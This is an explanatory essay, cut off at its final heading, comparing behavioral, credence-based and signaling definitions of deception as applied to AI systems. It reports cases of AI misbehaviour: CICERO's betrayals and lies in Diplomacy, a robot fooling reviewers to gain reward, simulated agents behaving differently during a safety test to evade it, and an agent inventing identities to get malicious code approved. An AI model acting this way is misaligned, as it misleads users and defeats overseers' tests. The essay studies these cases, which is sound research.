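# Behavioral and causal-model definitions of deception in AI safety research

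## Deception, belief and the two parties

AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, use *deception* for certain kinds of conduct by which an AI system misleads a person. Philosophers have mostly defined deception by the deceiver's mental states. Because nobody has settled whether AI systems have minds in the relevant sense, several researchers have written *behavioral* definitions, which identify deception by patterns of conduct and their effects, without requiring that the deceiver have mental states. Some of these definitions are in ordinary prose, while others use causal models, which represent a situation with variables and arrows that show which variables influence which.

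A case from November 2026 shows why it is awkward to include the deceiver's mind in a definition of deception. Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed $3,934.17 in rent. On November 8 an email signed with the name of her apartment complex asked what payment date would suit her. She proposed November 30, and the reply, according to Sukheja, in *Woman evicted from North Carolina home*, was: "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." The complex evicted her on November 19. By her account, a leasing agent then told her that the complex's AI assistant, Olivia, had written the emails and had granted the extension by mistake. Olivia's messages were supposed to be labeled as coming from an AI, but the ones Mack received were not, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, and one of them offered sympathy about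 a hole in her bathroom ceiling. "I thought it was someone from the office," she told a local news station. A court had already ruled for the complex in October, and the property manager maintains that the emails did not change the court's order. He neither confirmed nor denied that an AI system sent them, according to Jennings, in *Raleigh Tenant Gets An Email Saying She Has Until The 30th*.

If Mack's account is right, she came to believe, falsely, that a person in the leasing office was writing to her and that she had until the end of the month. We can find out what she believed by asking her. It is harder to find out what Olivia believed or intended, and Olivia may have had no beliefs or intentions at all. Here, the *deceiver* is the party whose conduct misleads, and the *target* is the party who is misled. These labels describe roles and do not imply blame.

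### The traditional definition

J. E. Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad, since a white object that looks red in odd lighting would then be a deceiver.

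There is a possible counterexample to the last part of that wording. Suppose Michael has no view about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. It seems natural to say that he has deceived her, although he never believed the bridge was dangerous. To cover such cases, the philosopher Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. Mahon does not find the counterexample compelling, but the amended wording is more useful for AI. With this change, the traditional definition says that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

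Two of the definition's clauses are about the deceiver. The intention clause requires the deceiver to cause the belief on purpose, and the lack-of-belief clause requires the deceiver not to share it. The false-belief clause is about the target, who must end up believing something false.

In the Raleigh emails, Mack's two mistaken beliefs satisfy the false-belief clause. A machine can easily satisfy the lack-of-belief clause, because a system with no beliefs does not believe that the tenant has until November 30. The same system would fail the stricter wording, which requires a contrary belief. Whether the emails were deceptive therefore depends on whether Olivia intended Mack to hold those mistaken beliefs, and people dispute this kind of fact about AI systems.

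Philosophers have proposed several other amendments. Some add that a person can deceive by maintaining a false belief that someone would otherwise have lost. Others require that the false belief be caused in a particular way. On their view, Andrew does not deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe there are vampires in England, but he does if he convinces Ben by writing a book that claims to prove it. Still others count making someone lose a true belief, or keeping her from gaining one, which Mahon suggests is better described as leaving her ignorant. These amendments differ on how the target's beliefs must change and by what means, but all of them require a target with beliefs, so a creature without beliefs cannot be deceived. Mahon notes that the traditional definition extends to anything capable of having beliefs, perhaps including chimpanzees, dogs and infants.

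On the traditional account, a liar tells another person something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. She has lied even if nobody believes her, whereas deceiving requires success. Deceiving does not require a statement, since a householder can do it by packing a bag as though for a holiday, in order to catch a thief. If Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, she misleads him without meaning to. She has not lied, and many philosophers, though not all, would say she has not deceived him either. A false statement may also mislead nobody. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness tip about a homicide. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* reports that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached detectives, and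 that Anthropic says the model wrote it as sample content for a practice task, with no aim of misleading the police.

### Leaving out the deceiver's mind

Berger notes in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions of AI deception often stay at the level of behavior because whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions is heavily debated. More data about the systems would not by itself end the debate, because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Many hold that a believer must have a representation of the relevant fact in its head or mind, stored and used in the right way. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if it behaves in complex ways that an observer can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have beliefs. Yet according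 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers would not want to say that any existing chess program literally believes that it should get its queen out early.

People who test AI systems cannot wait for that to be resolved. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research lab, used the word "deception" to describe an agent that had invented identities to get people to approve malicious code (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*).

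An older example shows why some researchers define deception without reference to the deceiver's mind. Meta built an AI system, CICERO, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. After an infrastructure failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Under the traditional definition, calling this message deceptive requires knowing at least whether CICERO intended the player to think it had a girlfriend, and perhaps also whether it believed it had none. Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues (2023), who recount the episode in *AI Deception*, use a definition that does not require an AI system literally to have beliefs or goals. They look instead for regular patterns of behavior that tend to create false beliefs in users. Their concern is risk, and arguments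 over definitions do little to help a society in which AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust. To reduce that risk, they argue, what matters is whether a system's behavior would count as deceptive in a human.

That deals with the intention clause and the lack-of-belief clause, but not the false-belief clause, which also names a mental state. Park and colleagues write of false beliefs in users. Berger quotes two behavioral definitions. Christian Tarsney's concerns statements that tend to move the addressee's beliefs away from those she would endorse with fuller information and time to think. Leonard Dung's concerns behavior that causes false beliefs or keeps someone from acquiring true ones. Each wording assumes that the target has beliefs, which behavior can make false or move in the wrong direction.

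Writers rarely remark on this, because the target is human and hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts that humans have beliefs. Berger's definition replaces beliefs, on both sides, with "g-beliefs", which are any states that guide behavior in the way beliefs do, in a language model, an animal or even a thermostat. But a footnote allows the reader to put plain "beliefs" back in where the target is human, which shows how natural the asymmetry is. The new term is there to cover machines and animals, since the everyday word is supposed to be safe for people.

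### What it is to have a belief

Some philosophers do not think that the everyday word is safe, and a few terms are needed to say why.

Philosophers use *belief* to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. A belief can be trivial or even unconscious. For example, a person who reaches for her coffee without looking up believes that the mug is on the desk.

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the usual account, she should pay up to $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open and nothing otherwise. A person can believe one proposition but not another in which she has higher credence. For example, she may have a credence of 0.9999 that her lottery ticket will lose and still regard the matter as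 open, yet simply believe that her son is at school, though her credence in that is somewhat lower. Definitions of deception based on belief and on credence could therefore give different results for the same target.

*Realism* about belief is the view that people really have beliefs. Some realists think a belief is something stored. For example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, a record of the fact stays in memory, and days later that record causes Kai to mention it. Others think beliefs are real patterns in what people do. When Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies, saying that she believes a hurricane may be coming describes a pattern in her behavior, roughly as calling a country equatorial describes its position even though no line is marked on the ground. Some philosophers would call this second view a mild instrumentalism, on which beliefs are real but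 less robustly so than mountains. It counts as realism here because it still implies that Heddy has beliefs.

*Eliminativism* about belief is the view that there are no beliefs, because nothing in the head or in behavior matches the everyday notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* explains the claim by contrasting light with demons. When physicists discovered that light is electromagnetic radiation, they revised the old idea of light but still held that light exists. When doctors came to understand the disorders once blamed on demons, they found nothing that could sensibly be identified with a demon and concluded that demons had never existed. Eliminativists argue mainly that everyday psychology is a mistaken theory, and they expect beliefs to be rejected as demons were. We might still say "she believes" even though it would not be literally true, just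 as we still say that the sun is going down.

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, other states and behavior. On this view, a belief is defined by what it does, whatever the brain is made of, just as a hard drive is defined by what it does in a computer, whether its parts are plastic or steel. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, the state that seeing rain tends to produce and that leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. The desire to stay dry is essential to this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who enjoys singing in the rain and so may leave his umbrella at home even when he is quite sure it will rain.

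Functionalism defines belief by what a state must do to count as one, but leaves open whether any state in people does it. It therefore does not by itself decide between realism and eliminativism. People have beliefs if some state fills the role well enough, but on David Lewis's version of the view, there is no such thing as belief if no state comes close to filling it.

Suppose the eliminativists are right, and consider Laura Mack again. They can accept that she received the emails, replied to them and stayed in her apartment, and that the complex locked her out eleven days before the date in the message. But they deny that she ever believed she had until November 30, so the false-belief clause seems to have nothing to apply to.

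Here, a definition of deception is *neutral* to the extent that it does not depend on whether realism or eliminativism about belief is true. The behavioral and causal-model definitions could each depend on this in three ways. Applying the definition could require finding a state that does not exist if humans have no beliefs. Its verdicts could change if something else stood in for belief. The reason for forbidding what it picks out could also depend on belief, if misleading Mack was wrong partly because it gave her a false belief, and not only because it upset her plans and led to the loss of her home.

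## Deception as the systematic production of false beliefs

In the journal version of *AI Deception* (2024), Park, Goldstein, O'Gara, Chen and Hendrycks define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in others", in order "to accomplish some outcome other than the truth". This definition replaces the intention clause of the traditional definition with an outcome that the false beliefs help to bring about.

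The word "systematic" excludes accidents. Park and colleagues distinguish deception from a chatbot's confabulations (false details it makes up) because confabulation does not by itself involve systematic manipulation. To count as deception, a false statement has to belong to a larger pattern that produces false beliefs, and that pattern has to be well explained as promoting some outcome, often one connected with the system's training. A mistaken extension like the one Laura Mack described would not qualify unless Olivia regularly sent such messages and they promoted some outcome.

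"False beliefs in others" concerns the effect of what a system says, so even a true statement can be deceptive. In Hoodwinked, a text-based game, one player secretly kills the others while the survivors vote on whom to banish. AI systems playing the killer often made true remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." Such remarks made players who had not witnessed the murder less likely to identify the killer. Park and colleagues vary their wording on how often the false belief must result. In one place the system "systematically causes" false beliefs, and in another its behavior only has to "tend towards" creating them. Under the second wording, a message that fails to convince one player could still be part of a deceptive pattern.

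The phrase "some outcome other than the truth" takes the place of a goal in a definition of human deception. A deceiver needs very little to meet this condition. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved of what they saw through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, and the reviewers approved, although it had never touched the ball. It received the reward because the reviewers falsely believed it had grasped the ball. Park and colleagues count this as deception even though the robot was not explicitly aware of the reviewers.

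### A promise to England and a myth about knuckles

In one game of Diplomacy, Meta's CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to protect England against any invasion there. Once England had accepted the promise, CICERO told Germany that the attack could begin. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO cannot have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

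CICERO's behavior fits the definition well because England came to believe, falsely, that France would protect it, and that belief helped CICERO towards winning the game. The behavior was also part of a pattern. In another case, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Meta had tried to prevent this by training CICERO on a "truthful" part of its data and to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

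Park and colleagues write that CICERO never intended to keep its promise to England, but their definition of deception does not require this to be true. The order of the messages, England's false belief and the advantage CICERO gained from it are enough to meet it. Their evidence for England's false belief, which the definition does require, is the transcript of the game.

Chatbots are a harder case. Language models often repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that frequent knuckle cracking can cause arthritis. Developers train these models to predict how a text will continue, and people often write down their misconceptions, so repeating them is often a good prediction. Park and colleagues call this deceptive because the model systematically causes false beliefs while optimizing for something other than accuracy.

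Whether the chatbot's sentence about knuckles should count as deception depends on how the false belief relates to the outcome. CICERO's plan would have gained nothing if England had not believed the promise, and the robot would have earned no reward if the reviewers had seen the gap between hand and ball. But the sentence about knuckles is an equally good prediction even if no reader believes it or sees it, so the reader's false belief is a side effect. The chatbot is therefore not deceptive if false beliefs must be "a means to accomplish" the outcome, as Park and colleagues describe them in their introduction. They also say, however, that they focus on patterns that result from optimizing for something other than truth, and the chatbot's behavior fits that description.

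The stricter wording seems better. Almost every AI system is optimized for something other than truth, so the looser wording would count nearly any regular mistake as deception as long as people believed it. According to *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, behavioral definitions do not consistently separate deception from error, and that criticism applies to the looser wording.

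Park and colleagues say that imitation is a more complex case than strategic deception, and they expect some readers to deny that a system deceives if it does not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. They reply that the cases pose connected risks and call for similar remedies. One remedy is an "AI lie detector", which would compare a system's outputs with what the system internally represents as true. This might work on a system that represents the truth and outputs something else. But if a model has learned the myth about knuckles as a fact, there is no mismatch to detect.

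More recent work has moved towards the looser reading. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 50 benchmarks related to deception in language models. They say they adopt Park and colleagues' definition, but they define deception as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". Their version leaves out the outcome and counts maintaining a false belief as well as causing one.

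Shi and colleagues treat hallucination, such as a fabricated citation, as the standard example of deception at the less goal-directed end of a spectrum, with CICERO's betrayals at the other end. Park and colleagues had set confabulation aside. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information, learned to agree with users, or had an objective that the user's belief would serve. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, we can call the output deceptive without knowing which explanation is right, which they treat as a separate empirical question. A November 2025 survey, also titled *AI Deception*, departs from Park and colleagues by starting from animal signaling and requiring that deception benefit the system.

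### Whose beliefs are in doubt

In an appendix, Park and colleagues address the worry that a system without beliefs or desires cannot deceive anyone. They answer that the false beliefs in their examples, taken together, are hard to regard as coincidences, and that we can recognize the pattern without deciding whether the system literally has goals.

They then apply the idea to two sceptical accounts of language models. In the first, a model plays roles and does not really believe what it says. They reply that the danger is then that AI systems learn to adopt deceptive roles. In the second, a model is a "stochastic parrot", which predicts the next word without understanding it. They reply that some of its predictions still lead people to true beliefs and others to false ones, and that researchers can form and test hypotheses about which kind it will produce.

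In the appendix, Park and colleagues also argue from functionalism that today's AI systems may have beliefs and goals. In support of functionalism, they point out that mammals, birds and octopuses can all feel pain although their brains are built very differently. On one functionalist theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. We explain what people do by saying what they wanted and how they thought they could get it. Park and colleagues argue that if we cannot explain behavior without beliefs and desires, we have good reason to think that beliefs and desires exist. They think the same kind of explanation works for CICERO, which, on their account, claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend because its goal was to win by building trust.

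They admit that other functionalists are stricter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs and desires must be states that can be true or false of the world, that cause things, and that largely behave as everyday psychology assumes. Whether AI systems have such states is an open question.

The definition does not depend on the argument that AI systems have beliefs. Even if CICERO has no beliefs or goals, its promise to England is deceptive by the definition, because the promise gave England a false belief that helped CICERO to win. Park and colleagues leave open whether AI systems have beliefs, but throughout the appendix they assume that humans do. In their reply about parrots, they sort a model's outputs by whether they induce true or false beliefs in people. Their argument for beliefs in machines starts from how well beliefs explain human behavior and extends that explanation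 to AI. They even describe the false beliefs that AI systems cause as "easily observed".

Park and colleagues give an example of deception from an experiment on simulated evolution, in which researchers used a safety test to eliminate AI agents that replicated too fast. The agents that survived replicated slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. But Park and colleagues' definition requires a false belief, and few people would say that a safety test believes anything. The example therefore meets the definition only if the target was the researchers who relied on the test.

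### Tarsney and Dung on the target

To apply Park and colleagues' definition, someone has to judge that the target's new belief is false. Tarsney (2024) wants to avoid relying on that judgment in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. He imagines a system that conceals evidence about vaccine side effects so that people will reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. If the standard is what people ought to believe given the evidence, the system has done nothing wrong. That standard also lets the system's developers or regulators decide what people ought to believe. Tarsney instead compares the target's beliefs with the target's own considered view.

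He defines a statement as deceptive *with respect to a question* if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about the question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Under these conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. They are only *semi*-ideal because she may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusion. She endorses a belief if, under these conditions, she regards it as appropriate for her actual circumstances. This is usually the belief she would form herself under semi-ideal conditions.

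In the simplest case, the question has two possible answers, and the target has a credence in one of them. Suppose her credence that a used car is reliable is 0.3, and that under semi-ideal conditions she would endorse 0.6. A statement that lowers her credence to 0.2 is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 0.95, because it moves her from 0.3 to 0.35 away from the credence she would endorse. A statement that raises it to 0.5 is not deceptive, because it moves her closer to 0.6.

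Near the boundary, whether a statement counts as deceptive depends on how we measure distance. If her credence rises from 0.3 to 0.88, it ends up 0.28 away from the credence she would endorse, which is a slight improvement. But for more complicated questions, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes misplaced near-certainty more heavily. Using that divergence from the credence she would endorse, the same rise increases the distance from about 0.19 to about 0.25, so the statement is deceptive.

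Tarsney's definition applies easily to the chatbot. If the public evidence would persuade a reader that cracking her knuckles is harmless, a statement that makes her more worried about arthritis is deceptive with respect to that question, whatever the model was optimizing for. The drawback is that an innocent mistake can be just as deceptive as a deliberate scheme.

CICERO's promise is less straightforward because its plan with Germany was private. If "publicly available" is read literally, England would not see that plan under semi-ideal conditions. England might still have become suspicious by studying CICERO's record of broken agreements, if that record were public. Without such a record, the definition could exclude a simple lie about what the speaker is about to do. Park and colleagues' definition covers such a lie because it compares England's belief with what CICERO actually planned.

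Beyond a false belief, the definition also requires the target to have beliefs about the question that a statement can change. There must also be a fact about what she would endorse if she were better informed, though that view need not be true. If she would still distrust vaccines after reading everything available, an accurate statement that reassures her about them counts as deceptive.

The minimal condition for being capable of deception in Dung's *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (2025) is the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. This treats the target as Park and colleagues' definition does, but requires the deceiver to have goals of its own. The chatbot is therefore a doubtful case, since predicting text may be only its developers' goal for it. Dung compares systems that meet the condition along five dimensions: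 skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. All five describe the deceiver, and even when two systems have very different profiles, the target acquires a false belief in both cases.

### The objection that everything misleads

A general objection to defining deception by its effect on beliefs is that almost anything a system tells a person will move her away from the truth about *something*. Suppose an app correctly tells a commuter that the 8:10 train is cancelled. She now has an accurate belief about the 8:10, but she also becomes more confident that the whole line is disrupted, which it is not. Nearly every output is deceptive if one such false update is enough, and no output is deceptive if the person has to be misled about everything.

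Defining deception as *knowingly* misleading someone does not help much, because a highly capable system could predict many of the false conclusions that people will draw from what it tells them, and it would still have to say something.

Under Tarsney's definition, a statement is deceptive only with respect to a particular question, so the fact that every statement misleads about something is no longer alarming. The app's message is deceptive about whether the line is disrupted and not about whether the 8:10 is running, and both verdicts can be right. But someone now has to decide which questions matter. The obvious one is whether the 8:10 is running if the commuter asked about that train, but the state of the line matters more if she is deciding whether to take taxis for the rest of the week.

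The stricter reading of Park and colleagues' definition provides another way to exclude the commuter's mistake about the line, because the mistake does not help the app achieve any outcome. This reading rules out most incidental mistakes without requiring anyone to choose a question, but it depends on what purpose the false belief serves.

People who object to defining deception by its effects on beliefs often think that the definition must also consider the speaker's purpose. Two physics teachers might give the same simplified and partly false account of the atom, one as a first step towards a better account and the other to manipulate the class. The students' beliefs change in the same way, yet we would ordinarily say that only the second teacher deceived them. Specifying a question does not distinguish the teachers, because they mislead their students about the same questions to the same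 degree. Tarsney's definition must therefore classify both teachers the same way. It might count neither as deceptive, since a well-informed student could endorse the simplified account as appropriate for a beginner.

Tarsney would probably accept this. He wants standards that limit how AI systems affect people, and a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". It is reasonable to treat the teachers alike for that purpose. But the definition leaves out part of what we ordinarily mean by deception.

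### Measuring what the target believes

In principle, we could test a system for deceptiveness by asking people what they believe before and after they read its output, then comparing their answers with what they endorse once they have all the relevant information and time to think. Tarsney describes this procedure and estimates that it would take thousands of hours of human work for even a single model, which makes it unrealistic at scale.

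Most existing tests check whether a model's outputs are false. This is easier than testing whether anyone came to believe them, but it provides little evidence about belief. All 50 of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabricated content, typically by comparing outputs with known facts or human judgments. Only three of the 50 touch on statements that are true but misleading, which require working out what a recipient would infer.

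Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried to measure the listener's beliefs directly. They had pairs of language models talk to each other in four settings: a seller tried to persuade a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over a set of items. The potential deceiver knew the relevant facts, such as whether the house had a garage. The listener had no instructions to be suspicious.

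Their main measure is *belief misalignment*. They represent the facts as a list φ of *k* features, each 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, and the listener's beliefs as a matching list *b* of numbers. If the deceiver speaks *n* times, the score is

(‖φ − *b*ₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖₁) / *n*,

where *b*₀ is the listener's beliefs before the deceiver has spoken and *b*ₙ is her beliefs at the end. The double bars mean that we take the gap between belief and fact for each feature and add the gaps up. A positive score means that the conversation has left the listener further from the truth.

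For example, suppose a house has a large kitchen and a quiet street but no garage, and a buyer begins with a credence of 0.5 in each of the three features. Her total gap is 1.5. If the seller's only message is that there is a garage, and her credence in the garage rises to 0.9, the total becomes 1.9 and the score is 0.4. Now suppose the seller tells the same lie but also sends two true messages, about the kitchen and the street, and all three credences rise to 0.9. The gaps are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the total falls to 1.1, and the score is −0.4 divided by three messages, or about −0.13. By this measure she is better off, although the seller has deceived her about the garage, because the measure adds the features together instead of scoring each one separately.

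To test whether belief misalignment matches what people mean by deception, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 annotators to rate 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.738 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction and 0.609 for the share of statements that a language model judged false. With 60 dialogues, the gap between the top two could easily be chance. The larger gap between these two and the share of false statements is better evidence that people care about what a listener ends up believing as well as how many false statements she hears.

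The study's best-known finding is that models deceived in about 26 percent of dialogue turns without being instructed to. This figure appears to come not from belief misalignment but from a simpler measure, in which a language model judged whether each of the deceiver's messages was deceptive. The rates on that measure in the four settings were 0.364, 0.124, 0.170 and 0.395, which average 0.263. Average belief misalignment was 0.41 after Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, but that is not a rate of deception. The original score can be negative, so if the rescaling was linear, 0.5 would mean that the listener was on balance no better or worse informed than before.

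Comparisons between models are easier to interpret. In the house setting, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.67. (The paper's text gives 0.52 in one place, but the 235 percent increase it reports fits 0.67.) In the nutrition setting, instruction training lowered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.44 to 0.13. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that such training discourages misinformation in cooperative tasks but can encourage deception where it helps the model succeed. Both models were already old by 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

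In all these results, the listener is a language model, and another language model estimates its beliefs as numbers from the conversation so far. The human annotators rated the deceiver as outside observers, not as targets of the deception. Abdulhai and colleagues nevertheless found the measure useful for training. When they used reinforcement learning to penalize the smaller Llama model for belief misalignment, its estimated misalignment in the house setting was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-trained version, a reduction of 77.6 percent. Its reward for succeeding at the task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

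## Deception as a signal that benefits its sender

Biologists faced the problem of defining deception without the deceiver's mind before AI researchers did, because they study animals whose intentions and beliefs are hard to measure. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, count a signal as deceptive when it meets three conditions:

1. A receiver registers a signal, Y, from a signaler.
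2. The receiver's response benefits the signaler, and it would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. In this instance, X is not the case.

Fireflies are the standard example. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash to find mates, and receptive females flash back. Predatory females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate that reply and eat the males they attract. When the entomologist James Lloyd imitated a *Photinus* male's flash, a *Photuris* female sometimes replied, and when he switched to another species' pattern, she often changed her reply to match. According to Time's *Fireflies Fatales*, a female can imitate at least three species and catches at least one in ten of the males she tries to lure. Eating them also gives her a toxin that protects her from her own predators, according to The Conversation's *Why some fireflies become femme fatales in their race for survival*.

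Here Y is the answering flash and X is the presence of a receptive *Photinus* female. The male registers the flash and flies towards it. His approach benefits the hunter, and it would be appropriate if the flash meant that a mate was there. There is no mate, so the flash is deceptive.

This verdict doesn't depend on whether the hunter intends anything or whether the male believes he has found a mate. The definition doesn't require the male to hold a false belief, only to register the flash, which even a light sensor can do. Searcy and Nowicki regard the mental states of both animals as largely irrelevant, since a false alarm should do the same good and harm whether or not the signaler can form an intention and the receiver a belief. The definitions of Park, Tarsney and Dung drop only the requirements about the deceiver's beliefs and intentions, while this one also drops the requirement about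 the target's beliefs.

### From animals to language models

Searcy and Nowicki adapted their definition from one that the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986, which did not require the signaler to benefit. Mitchell recognized that his version could not separate deception from error. If a monkey mistakes a shadow for a leopard and gives an alarm call, the others flee, which would be appropriate if there were a leopard. Searcy and Nowicki call this an error unless the caller benefits from the others' response. For them, an animal benefits if the response increases its fitness, meaning the representation of its genes in later generations.

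Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, apply this definition to AI systems that communicate with people. They choose it because it does not require attributing intent to the system. They suggest replacing fitness with the system's training objective, so that a person's response benefits the system if it raises the system's reward or lowers its loss (the penalty that training reduces). This is more practical than fitness because developers design the objective and can measure it. Alternatively, they suggest using whatever goal the system appears to pursue in situations unlike its training.

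The simulated robot that put its hand between the camera and the ball clearly meets this definition. The reviewers' approval rewarded the robot and would have been appropriate if the picture had meant that the robot was holding the ball. A chatbot trained only to predict text gains nothing from a reader's response to the myth about knuckles, so its statement is an error rather than deception. The same statement could be deceptive from a chatbot trained on users' approval, if users approve of answers that match their beliefs.

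Kenton and colleagues change the definition only by counting a withheld signal as a possible Y. Searcy and Nowicki had left this out because animals competing for mates or territory do not expect cooperation. They doubted that withholding a signal was deceptive even among cooperating animals. If a bird calls its flock only when it finds more food than it can eat, its silence about a small find deprives the others of useful information but does not break the convention. Kenton and colleagues want AI systems to cooperate with people, so they treat such silence as potentially deceptive. They also count white lies as deception, since the definition does not require the receiver to be harmed.

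*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a functional definition close to Mitchell's, in which deception misrepresents the truth in a way that can change the recipient's behavior, typically to the deceiver's benefit.

### Signals that move probabilities

The biological definition depends on what a signal means. In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) offers an alternative that measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. He wants a theory that works even for bacteria, which exchange signals but have no plausible mental life.

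Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give his formula for the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q*:

*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂( *P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*) ),

where *P*(*q*) is the probability of the state before the signal and *P*(*q* | *m*) is its probability given the signal. The result is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if it makes the state less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it raises the probability of a false state or lowers the probability of the true one. It is deceptive if, in addition, the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

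Suppose that a patch of grass contains a receptive *Photinus* female with probability 0.15, a hunting *Photuris* with probability 0.05, and neither with probability 0.8. Mates always answer a male's flash, but mimicry is new and a hunter answers only one time in fifty. After an answering flash, the probability of a mate rises to about 0.993, and the probability of a hunter falls from 0.05 to about 0.007. If the flash came from a hunter, it carries about −2.9 bits of information about the true state, so it is badly misleading.

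If mimicry spreads until every hunter answers, the probability of a mate given a flash is 0.75 and the probability of a hunter is 0.25. Both are five times what they were before the flash, so the flash carries about +2.3 bits of information about each. A hunter's flash is still misleading by Skyrms's definition because it raises the probability of a mate who is not there, even though it raises the probability that a hunter is present by the same factor.

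Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that such a signal does not mislead. They compare it to a game in which a ball is under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probabilities change from one third each to one half, one half and zero. The probability you give to one wrong cup has gone up, but you have still learned something. They would call a signal misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. They accept that once mimicry has become established in this way, the hunter's flash is sneaky but not deceptive.

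This is hard to accept, because the male still flies to his death in response to an imitation of a mate. The biological definition still counts the flash as deceptive, as long as the flash still means a mate. Fallis and Lewis are right about the cups, but their correction excludes the example that the theory was supposed to explain.

The probabilities can come from frequencies rather than anyone's credences. In the firefly calculation, they come from how often mates and hunters are present and how often they answer, and the male need not have any degree of confidence. The right source is less obvious with people. Laura Mack received a particular message about a debt, and there was no long record of similar messages from which to calculate how often they are wrong. The natural way to apply Skyrms's definition to her is to ask how confident she was, which reintroduces her mental states.

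### What counts as a benefit

A definition that requires the sender to benefit must specify what the benefit is measured against. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have received if the receiver had known the truth. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal, but would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth and 12 from an uninformative signal. The sender benefits by Skyrms's standard, but selection would make the misleading signal rarer over time, so the signal may be an accident. A chatbot's false answer might likewise earn more reward than an honest one but less than changing the subject. Training would then tend to discourage the false answer, even though the chatbot benefited from it by Skyrms's standard.

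Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit requirement. People sometimes tell lies that cost them something and help the listener, and these still seem to be deception. On their account, something is deceptive if it misinforms and its function is to cause misinformation or to keep another party from getting a piece of information. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists, so a heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump. A monkey's mistaken alarm call misinforms but is not deceptive, because misinforming is not why monkeys give alarm calls. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* extends this approach to people, who may mislead without intending to, through behavior that has this function.

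For an AI system, the corresponding question is whether training reinforced the behavior *because* it misled people. In the robot's case, training did, since the trick earned approval only by giving reviewers the wrong impression. This seems a better test than asking whether one response happened to increase the reward, but it requires knowing why the behavior developed, and an observer may be unable to learn that from the finished system.

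### Beliefs on both sides

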